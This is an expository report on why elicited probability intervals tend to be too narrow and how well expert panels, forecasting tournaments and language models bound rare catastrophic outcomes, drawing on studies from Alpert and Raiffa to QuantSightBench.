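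Longer training had mixed results in the other studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review. Schaefer and Borcherding put 22 students through four sessions with feedback after each, and misses fell from 39% to 12%. Pickhardt and Wallace found smaller improvements. Misses fell from 32% to 20% in a group that had five sessions, and from 46% to 24% in a group that had six. Part of the difference may be due to the questions. Schaefer and Borcherding asked what percentage of a group gave a particular answer, which has to lie between 0% and 100%. On two questions of that kind, Alpert and Raiffa's untrained students had missed only 17% of the time.

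Some help that seemed sensible made no difference to people's intervals or made them worse. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that the range between their 25% and 75% quantiles held half the probability. Most of those who adjusted the range made it narrower, and 47% of the true values fell outside the 1% and 99% quantiles. Brown gave 31 people extensive historical data with each of 14 questions, such as eight years of the consumer price index for a forecast of its level six months later. The true value still fell outside their ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, the range from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the true value.

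### One range or two bounds

An assessor can ask for an 80% interval directly, or ask separately for a value that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding and a value that it has a 90% chance of staying below. Both methods leave out 20% of the probability, so a consistent person who leaves out 10% at each end would give the same interval either way.

*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts a 2004 study in which Soll and Klayman found people more overconfident when they gave a single range than when they stated each bound separately. In an essay on why people give narrow intervals, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite a comparison at the 80% level in which single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and separately stated bounds 57%. The change of wording produced a large gain, but the separate bounds still missed more than twice as often as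 they should have. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that a second question makes people search their memory again and find more evidence.

Separate questions also suit tail bounds because someone who wants a 95% quantile can ask for it directly. The upper end of a 90% range is a 95% quantile only if the respondent left 5% of the probability outside each end, and asking for a 90% range does not specify that split.

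Asking for the two ends of an interval separately does not always help. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had 103 Pittsburgh residents predict the city's high temperature a month ahead. The residents' 90% ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, and so did the intervals between their separately stated 5% and 95% quantiles. Each person answered in both formats, so one answer may have influenced the other. But Alpert and Raiffa had also asked for each quantile separately, and 46% of the true values still fell outside the resulting intervals.

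### Judging a value that is already on the table

The assessor can also fix the amount and ask for the probability. People seem to know more about their uncertainty when they judge an interval than when they produce one. Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for 90% intervals around quantities such as the population of Spain, then asked them how often those intervals would contain the truth. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, they answered around 50%. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) also found less overconfidence when people assessed a given interval than when they produced their own.

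Lichtenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked five small groups of students about 20 quantities in different ways. When students set quantiles, 34% of the true values fell outside their 1% and 99% quantiles. Another group stated the probability that the quantity exceeded each of five given values, for instance that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the range those answers implied. A group that gave odds did equally well, but 20% of the true values fell outside the range for a group that marked odds on a logarithmic scale.

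This is the largest improvement in these comparisons, but each group had only seven to nine people. The experimenters also chose the values, and a list of five plausible populations gives respondents a hint about the true figure. An assessor asking about the damage from a new kind of cyberattack doesn't know enough to provide such a hint.

An assessor can estimate an extreme quantile by asking for the chance of a loss above $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and interpolating to the level of interest. In 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin devised a procedure that adjusts the interval after each answer. People first state the probability that an interval around some value contains the truth. The next interval is narrower if that probability is above the target level and wider if it is below, and this continues until the stated probability matches the target. The resulting intervals were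 less overprecise than ones people produced directly, although Haran and colleagues note that people went back to narrow intervals as soon as the format changed.

The same procedure could find a single upper bound by raising the amount until the respondent puts the chance of exceeding it at 1 in 10,000. The bound's accuracy would depend on how well the respondent can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance, which none of these experiments tested.

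### Bins across the whole range

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), which divides all possible values into bins and has the respondent spread 100% probability across them. The Pittsburgh experiment used nine bins, from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above". The method is meant to make people consider extreme values that would not otherwise occur to them.

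They compared 90% intervals computed from the bins with 90% ranges that people stated directly.

| Question | People | Coverage, direct range | Coverage, bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

Intervals from bins contained the true value more often than direct ranges in all three experiments, but they reached the nominal level only in Pittsburgh. The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than one would expect from their numbers of participants. The actual temperatures in Pittsburgh were all between 67°F and 73°F, so the experiment was close to asking 103 people a single question. In the third experiment, each person answered 16 questions, and the intervals from bins were twice as wide as the direct ranges (36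 years versus 18).

Haran and colleagues' algorithm turns bin probabilities into a 90% interval, but it can leave out more probability at one end than the other. It starts from the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until it has collected 90%, taking only a fraction of the last one. Suppose a respondent assigns 8% to the values 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. The algorithm leaves out 8% at the bottom and 2% at the top, so the upper end is a 98% quantile. With the percentages in reverse order, the upper end would be a 92% quantile. An assessor who wants an upper bound should therefore add up probability from the top bin downwards instead of using the interval.

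That works only below the open-ended top bin. Suppose someone gives a 6% chance to losses of $20–50 million and 3% to anything above $50 million. If probability is spread evenly within the $20–50 million bin, the 95% quantile is about $40 million. The 99% quantile is above $50 million, but the answers don't indicate how far above. Haran and colleagues treated the open-ended bins for Pittsburgh temperatures as 10 degrees wide, which is harmless for weather, but an assumed width would be arbitrary for the cost of a catastrophe.

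The number of bins also affects how wide people's intervals are. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, while people who saw ten used 4.2, so the finer bins produced narrower intervals. An assessor could therefore lower a bound just by dividing the same range into more bins.

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that the wider intervals reflected any change in belief. People shown a row of bins may feel they should put something in each, even those they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants predicted football results or other people's preferences, some filled in bins, and all then said how likely their best guess was to be right or nearly right.

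Across ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons found that filling in bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect, though they had expected it to make people less confident. In a study with 1,816 participants, it raised the stated chance of being within five percentage points of the truth by more than four percentage points, with no gain in accuracy. They replicated the wider intervals in most of the studies where they checked, but could not replicate another finding from the presidents experiment, that people who had used bins later gave wider ranges in the ordinary format.

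If the extra width comes from the layout of the form, there is no reason to expect it to be the right amount on a new subject. This matters even to an assessor who needs only a bound that holds, whether or not the respondent believes in it. An older study of weather forecasts shows that bins can produce badly calibrated distributions. Staël von Holstein had 28 participants spread probability over four or eight categories of temperature or rainfall. A quarter of the outcomes fell below the 7% quantile of their stated distributions, and another quarter fell above the 79% quantile.

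### Letting experts name their own confidence

In every format so far, the assessor chooses either the probability or the amount. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) let the expert choose both. In their four-step question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence that the interval contains the truth. The assessor then rescales the interval to a common level. In three studies with specialists in public health and ecology, intervals rescaled to 80% contained the truth about 68% of the time, which is short of the target but better than most results for direct ranges. Like Teigen and Jørgensen's follow-up question, the last step lets experts admit that they don't fully trust the interval they have just given.

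The rescaling is usually linear. If an expert's best guess is $3 million, the highest plausible value is $8 million and the stated confidence is 70%, the upper end of the 80% interval is 3 + 5 × 80/70, or $8.7 million. This small adjustment does little harm at 80%, but linear scaling works badly at extreme levels because the multiplier can never exceed 100/70. The upper end barely rises, from $10.07 million for a 99% interval to $10.14 million for a 99.99% interval. Scaling by a normal curve instead gives $15.4 million and $21.8 million. The expert said nothing to favour either rule, so at these levels the bound comes mainly from the assessor's formula.

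### Why the intervals are too narrow

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) explained the pattern by small samples. A person asked for the population of an unfamiliar city recalls a few similar cities and treats their spread as the spread of all such cities. If someone recalls four cases and reports the lowest and highest as bounds, a true value from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking. It therefore lies outside the bounds 40% of the time, which is close to what Alpert and Raiffa observed. The person would need to recall 99 cases for the highest to serve as a 99% quantile, and 9,999 for a 99.99% quantile.

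This account also explains why people do better at judging a given value. Even in a small sample, the share of remembered cases above some amount is correct on average, while the range is nearly always too narrow. But being correct on average doesn't help much with rare events. If an event occurs in 1% of cases, a sample of four will contain no example of it 96% of the time, and the person will conclude that it doesn't happen. Asking people to judge a given value works best at moderate levels, but it could therefore still fail in the far tail.

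Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and move too little in either direction. If so, people who state the middle of the distribution first should set their extremes closer together. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that Selvidge found the reverse. When people gave the three middle quantiles first, 8% of the true values fell outside their 1% and 99% quantiles, compared with 16% when they gave the extremes first. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because people may have a best guess in mind before anyone asks for it. In a small study by Pitz, six people divided a range into three parts they considered equally likely, but later preferred to bet on the middle part. Pitz suspected that they were choosing based on their best guess.

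Yaniv and Foster proposed in 1995 that people trade accuracy against informativeness. An answer of "between 1 million and 1 billion" for the population of the United Kingdom is certain to be right but too wide to be useful. On this view, people give narrow intervals because they are trying to be helpful.

### Whether this is overconfidence at all

Mandelkern and his co-author build on that idea to argue that the evidence for overconfidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose people think of possible populations in steps of 10 million up to 100 million. An answer of "60 to 80 million" rules out eight of the ten possibilities, while "50 to 100 million" rules out only five, so a person who wants to be informative will narrow the range. Asking how likely the population is to exceed 60 million gives them no such incentive, because "95%" is no more specific an answer than "50%". In their simulation,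 agents with perfectly calibrated beliefs gave intervals that were much too narrow once they gave moderate weight to being informative.

The argument explains why people doubt their own intervals, why separate bounds do better than a single range, and why people mostly ignore the requested confidence level. In one study the essay cites, 99% intervals were no wider than 75% intervals. This makes no sense as a description of anyone's beliefs, but it is natural if people hear both requests as "roughly what is it?". Bahaj and colleagues found that the requested level similarly had little effect on the intervals given by two language models.

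One reader of the essay objected that narrow intervals may be best in conversation, but a researcher who requests 90% intervals is asking for something else, and respondents need only widen their answers. Another said that people would be irrational if they understood the request, were rewarded for calibration and still failed. The essay responds that few experiments reward honest intervals, and that people could easily game a reward for overall coverage. The interval score prevents that kind of gaming. But rewards may not be enough. Pickhardt and Wallace tried course credit and feedback from a scoring rule, and neither reduced the number of misses.

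Two further results suggest that the wish to be informative only partly explains why people's intervals are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa's students stated each quantile separately, which should have removed most of the pressure to be informative, yet their intervals still missed the true value 46% of the time. In one of Hu and Simmons's football studies, people put the chance that their prediction was within five points of the real score at 60.5% on average, when the true figure was 37.7%. Because that question asked for a probability, people couldn't make their answer more informative by narrowing an interval. Their beliefs therefore seem to be overconfident, as well as the intervals they state. A better question can correct only the part of the error that comes from people not expressing uncertainty they have.

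### Beyond the 99% quantile

Most of these experiments used intervals at the 80% or 90% level, or the 1% and 99% quantiles. The data at the 99.9% level are 500 answers from Alpert and Raiffa's second group, who stated their quantiles directly. Those answers were enough to reveal a failure rate of 40%, but even with no failures they would have been far too few, by the rule of three, to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. The evidence for the more promising formats comes from the 99% level or below, so nobody knows whether their advantage holds at higher levels.

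Correcting for overprecision with a standard formula is also risky. If people's errors followed a normal curve, an interval that contained the truth half the time would reach 90% coverage once it was 2.4 times as wide. Mandelkern and his co-author cite estimates that people would have to make their intuitive ranges 5 to 17 times as wide. The gap suggests that a few errors are much larger than a normal curve allows, and these errors matter most for a tail bound.

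Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this problem about the 1974 draft of the WASH-1400 reactor study. At each level of its analysis, the study assumed a lognormal distribution of failure rates defined by 5% and 95% limits. They warned that limits based on judgement might be grossly biased, and that errors at several levels would compound instead of cancelling. Suppose that, at just one level, an expert's 90% interval has only 50% coverage, with misses split evenly between the two sides. The upper limit is then a 75% quantile offered as a 95% quantile. If the median is right and the true distribution is lognormal, a bound extrapolated from that limit to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded will be exceeded about 1 time in 16.

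## Track records of expert panels and catastrophe forecasters

Lichtenstein and colleagues were criticising a draft of the reactor study WASH-1400, whose final version appeared in October 1975. Within four years, reviewers had criticised it and a real accident had tested its estimates. Few expert bounds on a catastrophe have been tested this way. Analysts can check most panels only on easier questions with known answers.

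### Two nuclear studies

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its analysts followed each possible accident through a series of safety systems, estimated how often each system would fail, and multiplied. Multiplying this way works only if the failures are independent, but one fire can disable two pumps at once. To allow for this, the analysts sometimes took the geometric mean of the probabilities for fully independent and fully dependent failures. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together once in a million demands if they are independent, and once in 1,000 if each always fails when the other does. The geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000, but nothing known about the pumps favours that figure over others between the two extremes.

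In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it could not determine whether the accident probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were "greatly understated". The group blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause, and questionable statistical methods.

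In March 1979, two months after the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. US commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in that time was 2.5% if the study's rate was right, and 22% if the true rate was ten times higher. The accident is evidence against the estimate, though one event isn't conclusive. In 2011 a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, the kind of common cause that the Lewis group had worried about.

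The Commission's next large study, NUREG-1150, took more care with its experts. Critics of the 1987 draft objected to how the team had chosen and questioned them, so the team repeated the exercise. The experts trained in stating probabilities, studied the issues, heard one another's evidence and then gave their distributions separately. The analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights. For the Surry plant in Virginia, which WASH-1400 had also studied, the final report of 1990 gave a mean core damage frequency of about 4 in 100,000 a year from causes inside the plant. The 5% and 95% quantiles were 0.68 and 13 in 100,000, a nineteenfold range. The team did not test the experts on questions with known answers, so it is unknown how often ranges like these contain the true value.

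### The classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts first and weighting their estimates by the results. His book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out the procedure, which he called the classical model.

1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the questions of interest and for a set of seed questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
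2. The analyst counts how many true seed values fell below the expert's 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50% quantiles, between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and above the 95% quantile. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would depart from those shares at least this much by luck. With N seeds, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the departure is 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
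4. The information score rewards narrow distributions. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over questions, where rᵢ is the share of a common background range that lies in each of the expert's four bins.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seeds.
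6. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

The weights depend mostly on calibration, because halving the width of every interval adds only about 0.6 to the information score, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, as these results for 20 seeds show.

| Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Coverage | Calibration score |
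|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 80% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.0001 |

The third and fourth experts get the same score, although the true value exceeded the third expert's upper bound four times and never exceeded the fourth's. As with two-sided coverage, the analyst has to count misses above the upper bound separately.

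Ten seed questions also provide little evidence about an expert's upper bounds alone. A calibrated expert has a 60% chance that none of the ten true values exceeds their 95% quantiles. The chance is still 20% for an expert whose 95% quantiles are exceeded 15% of the time, three times the intended rate.

Records from past panels show that specialists are overprecise about their own subjects too. In *Expert Elicitation* (2018), Colson and Cooke examined 320 experts from 33 professional panels held since 2006. Calibration scores were below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, for 227 of the experts, and below 0.005 for half of the 320. For comparison, an expert whose intervals contain the true value for only six of ten seed questions still scores 0.10 if the misses are split evenly above and below the intervals.

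### Whether to weight experts by performance

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seeds used to set them, which proves little. Robert Clemen (2008) therefore removed one seed at a time, set the weights on the rest, and scored the panel's forecast for the missing one. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objected that this test is biased because removing a seed that an expert answered badly improves the expert's record, which gives the expert more weight on that same seed.

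Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the performance weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, as measured by calibration times information. The advantage came from narrower distributions, since on the held-out questions the performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones but only about three quarters of the calibration score.

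Narrower distributions help someone choosing between plans based on a typical outcome. For an upper bound on a catastrophe, the lower calibration score is a serious drawback, and this evidence gives no reason to prefer performance weights. But Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) randomly shuffled 530 experts among panels and found that luck could not explain the differences in performance between experts in the original panels. A cautious analyst could use the seed questions to drop experts whose upper bounds are repeatedly too low, and weight the rest equally.

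### The ice-sheet panel

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used the classical model in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They asked 22 specialists how much melting and sliding ice from Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level. They weighted each specialist's answers by their performance on seed questions and reported combined results for the three ice sheets.

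| Warming scenario | Year | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2100 | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 2100 | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 5°C | 2200 | | 750 cm |

The 95% quantile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above two metres in the 5°C scenario once the expansion of warming seawater and melt from glaciers were added. Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider rises of that size. They also found that experts had become less certain since the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), mainly about how fast ice would flow into the sea.

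The upper quantile of a total depends on whether its parts tend to be high at the same time. For example, a warm ocean can destabilise ice in both West and East Antarctica, causing extreme losses from both at once. The panel therefore gave judgements about such links, and including them raised the estimates by roughly 15%. A later section covers how researchers have since put the panel's questions to language models.

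In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for total sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. It drew partly on the expert panel to describe that possibility because models disagree about whether and how fast large parts of the ice sheets could collapse.

Nobody will know for decades whether the 178 cm bound is reliable. The seed questions tested the experts on what scientists had already measured, and ice-sheet collapse might involve processes those measurements missed. The panel also gave no quantile above 95%. A lognormal curve fitted to its median and 95% quantile gives the ice-sheet contribution a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 8.6 metres, while a normal curve fitted to the same two points puts that threshold at 3.4 metres.

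### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters cannot be tested with seed questions about past human extinctions, because there have been none. The Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, mostly ones that resolved within two years. The experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast privately, then debated in teams and could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

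The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years) by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

Debate changed few minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025)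 suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

The organisers also offered no reward for accuracy on the main extinction figures, which are participants' own beliefs. They paid for accurate short-run forecasts, using a proper score, and for predicting what other participants would say about long-run risks. Participants who best predicted others' views gave lower risk estimates, but skill at predicting opinion doesn't establish skill at predicting extinction (see the section on scoring rules).

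The medians summarize forecasts that vary widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists the forecasts as yearly risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, the forecasts of extinction from AI range from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding people who answered exactly zero. The confidence intervals published with the medians are far narrower. For total extinction risk, the upper end is only two to five times the lower end in several groups. These intervals measure uncertainty about the group's median, so they are not bounds on the risk itself.

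Selection may also have affected the medians. Karger described the experts as a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger did not think dropout had much effect on the final medians, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts.

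### Percentages or odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different format. The new survey first listed ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then estimated the chance of each outcome by filling in X in "1-in-X".

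| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Public, percentages | Public, "1-in-X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 overall and 600,000 for AI, a far larger change than any argument or evidence in this report produces.

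The lower numbers aren't obviously better. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over a century. An estimate of extinction from all causes should not be much lower than that. Percentages don't give stable answers either. An earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities (2024) found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, though the most common single answer was about 1%. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the risk at 15%.

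The survey changed both the unit and the list of examples, so it can't show which mattered. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating them by giving one group percentages with rare examples and another group odds with only everyday examples. When the institute tried cutting the rarest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest number left. They might have meant that the risk was as low as anything they could think of, in which case their answers reflect the list more than the risk of extinction.

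An institute employee, replying to readers of the announcement, expected the change of format to affect experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed that the effect would be smaller but disagreed about how much that mattered. If the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by only a factor of 1,000, 0.38% would still become about 1 in 260,000. The institute had not yet run the test on either group when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024.

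Psychologists already had reason to expect people to misjudge such small probabilities. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overweight it when asked to think about it. If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would have policymakers act on the higher figure. That rule is safe, but it would make most of the forecaster's work pointless, since any sufficiently small answer would lead to the same policy.

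Researchers can test elicitation formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger demonstrated this by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. The comparison improved her estimate, but one person's answer is only an illustration.

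Pavel Atanasov was also leading a large experiment at the institute on questions of this kind. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not know if the result would hold up. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the tournament's design paper, had recommended letting forecasters practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where organisers can determine the true frequency. When the institute reported on the tournament's short-run questions in 2025, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work. So there is still no tested format for the range where catastrophe estimates usually lie.

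### The questions that resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
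|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes all happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one surprise would. Had they been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The experts gave the olympiad outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A planner who ignored anything below 5% would have prepared for it based on the experts' forecast but not the superforecasters'.

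Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Because the groups' errors run in both directions, an assessor can't correct them by shifting all technology forecasts the same way.

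Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Anyone who gives such events a probability near zero will appear skilled until one occurs.

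### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent AI forecasts failed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed that before July.

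Todd's own record is useful because it includes intervals. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. By Todd's count, three of five forecasts were inside their intervals or on course to be, and in the other two AI progress exceeded the upper bound. Five forecasts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

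Part of the explanation is that in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI's recent acceleration would last, Todd often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. That can be a reasonable best guess, but an upper bound has to cover the faster trend unless the forecaster has strong grounds to rule it out. It also has to cover the chance of further acceleration, which Todd also says got too little weight.

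Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-class problem was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. By Todd's account, AI seems to have done so in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even that summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

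Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. Alexander adds that some experts doubt there is any special problem with forecasts about AI. But superforecasters had made the same mistake about the olympiad, so a forecaster setting an upper bound on what AI will be able to do next should allow for making it again.

### From resolved questions to unresolved catastrophes

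Resolved questions can show that a forecaster's bounds keep failing or that a field is biased, but they provide much less evidence about who is right on extinction. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This is partly because the two sides expected similar things in the near future. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, for a follow-up project, the institute recruited 22 people with opposed views on AI risk by 2100. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had identified short-run questions whose answers might change their minds. The answer to the best of these would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point by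 2030.

Years without a catastrophe do even less to settle the disagreement. If each group's risk is spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first three years is 98.9% on the worried group's view and almost 100% on the sceptics', so survival is barely evidence for either. At that rate, it would take more than 600 years without a catastrophe to shift the odds between the two views by a factor of ten. The risk might instead rise sharply as AI improves, in which case the early years would be even weaker evidence.

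A shorter deadline doesn't help much in testing a forecast if the event is rare enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, and a few years without one would be very weak evidence against an estimate ten times higher.

Good calibration on many ordinary questions also doesn't establish that forecasts of catastrophes are reliable. A 2026 analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

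Karger suggests building up to catastrophes through questions where base rates gradually become less useful. Forecasters could first estimate the chance that lightning kills a random person this year, then the same chance in 50 years, when new technology may have changed it. Success on the second question would be better evidence of skill under uncertainty than success on the first. However, going from the second question to the chance that AI causes human extinction requires a jump that no past frequency supports, and Karger concedes that this jump is very hard to understand.

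## Tests of the intervals language models give

A language model can answer a thousand numerical questions in a day, so researchers can measure its coverage on far more questions than an expert panel could answer. So far, models' intervals at the 90% level and above have missed the true value at least twice as often as they should. Newer models do better than older ones, and they widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough. Teams of AI systems have almost caught up with professionals in forecasting tournaments, but tournament scores depend very little on the tails.

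### A thousand questions from the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals around 1,000 quantities taken from news articles, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. The models answered in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background note, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. The prompt for the search setting told each model that it was a calibrated forecaster and should give wide intervals if it found nothing relevant.

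Even with search, no model reached 90% coverage. These are the results for eight of the 11.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points. Chance could therefore have changed the order of neighbouring models, but it can't explain a shortfall of 11 points or more.

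These figures combine misses above and below the interval. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses split evenly, the true value exceeded its upper bound about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. If they were all above, the figure would be 21%.

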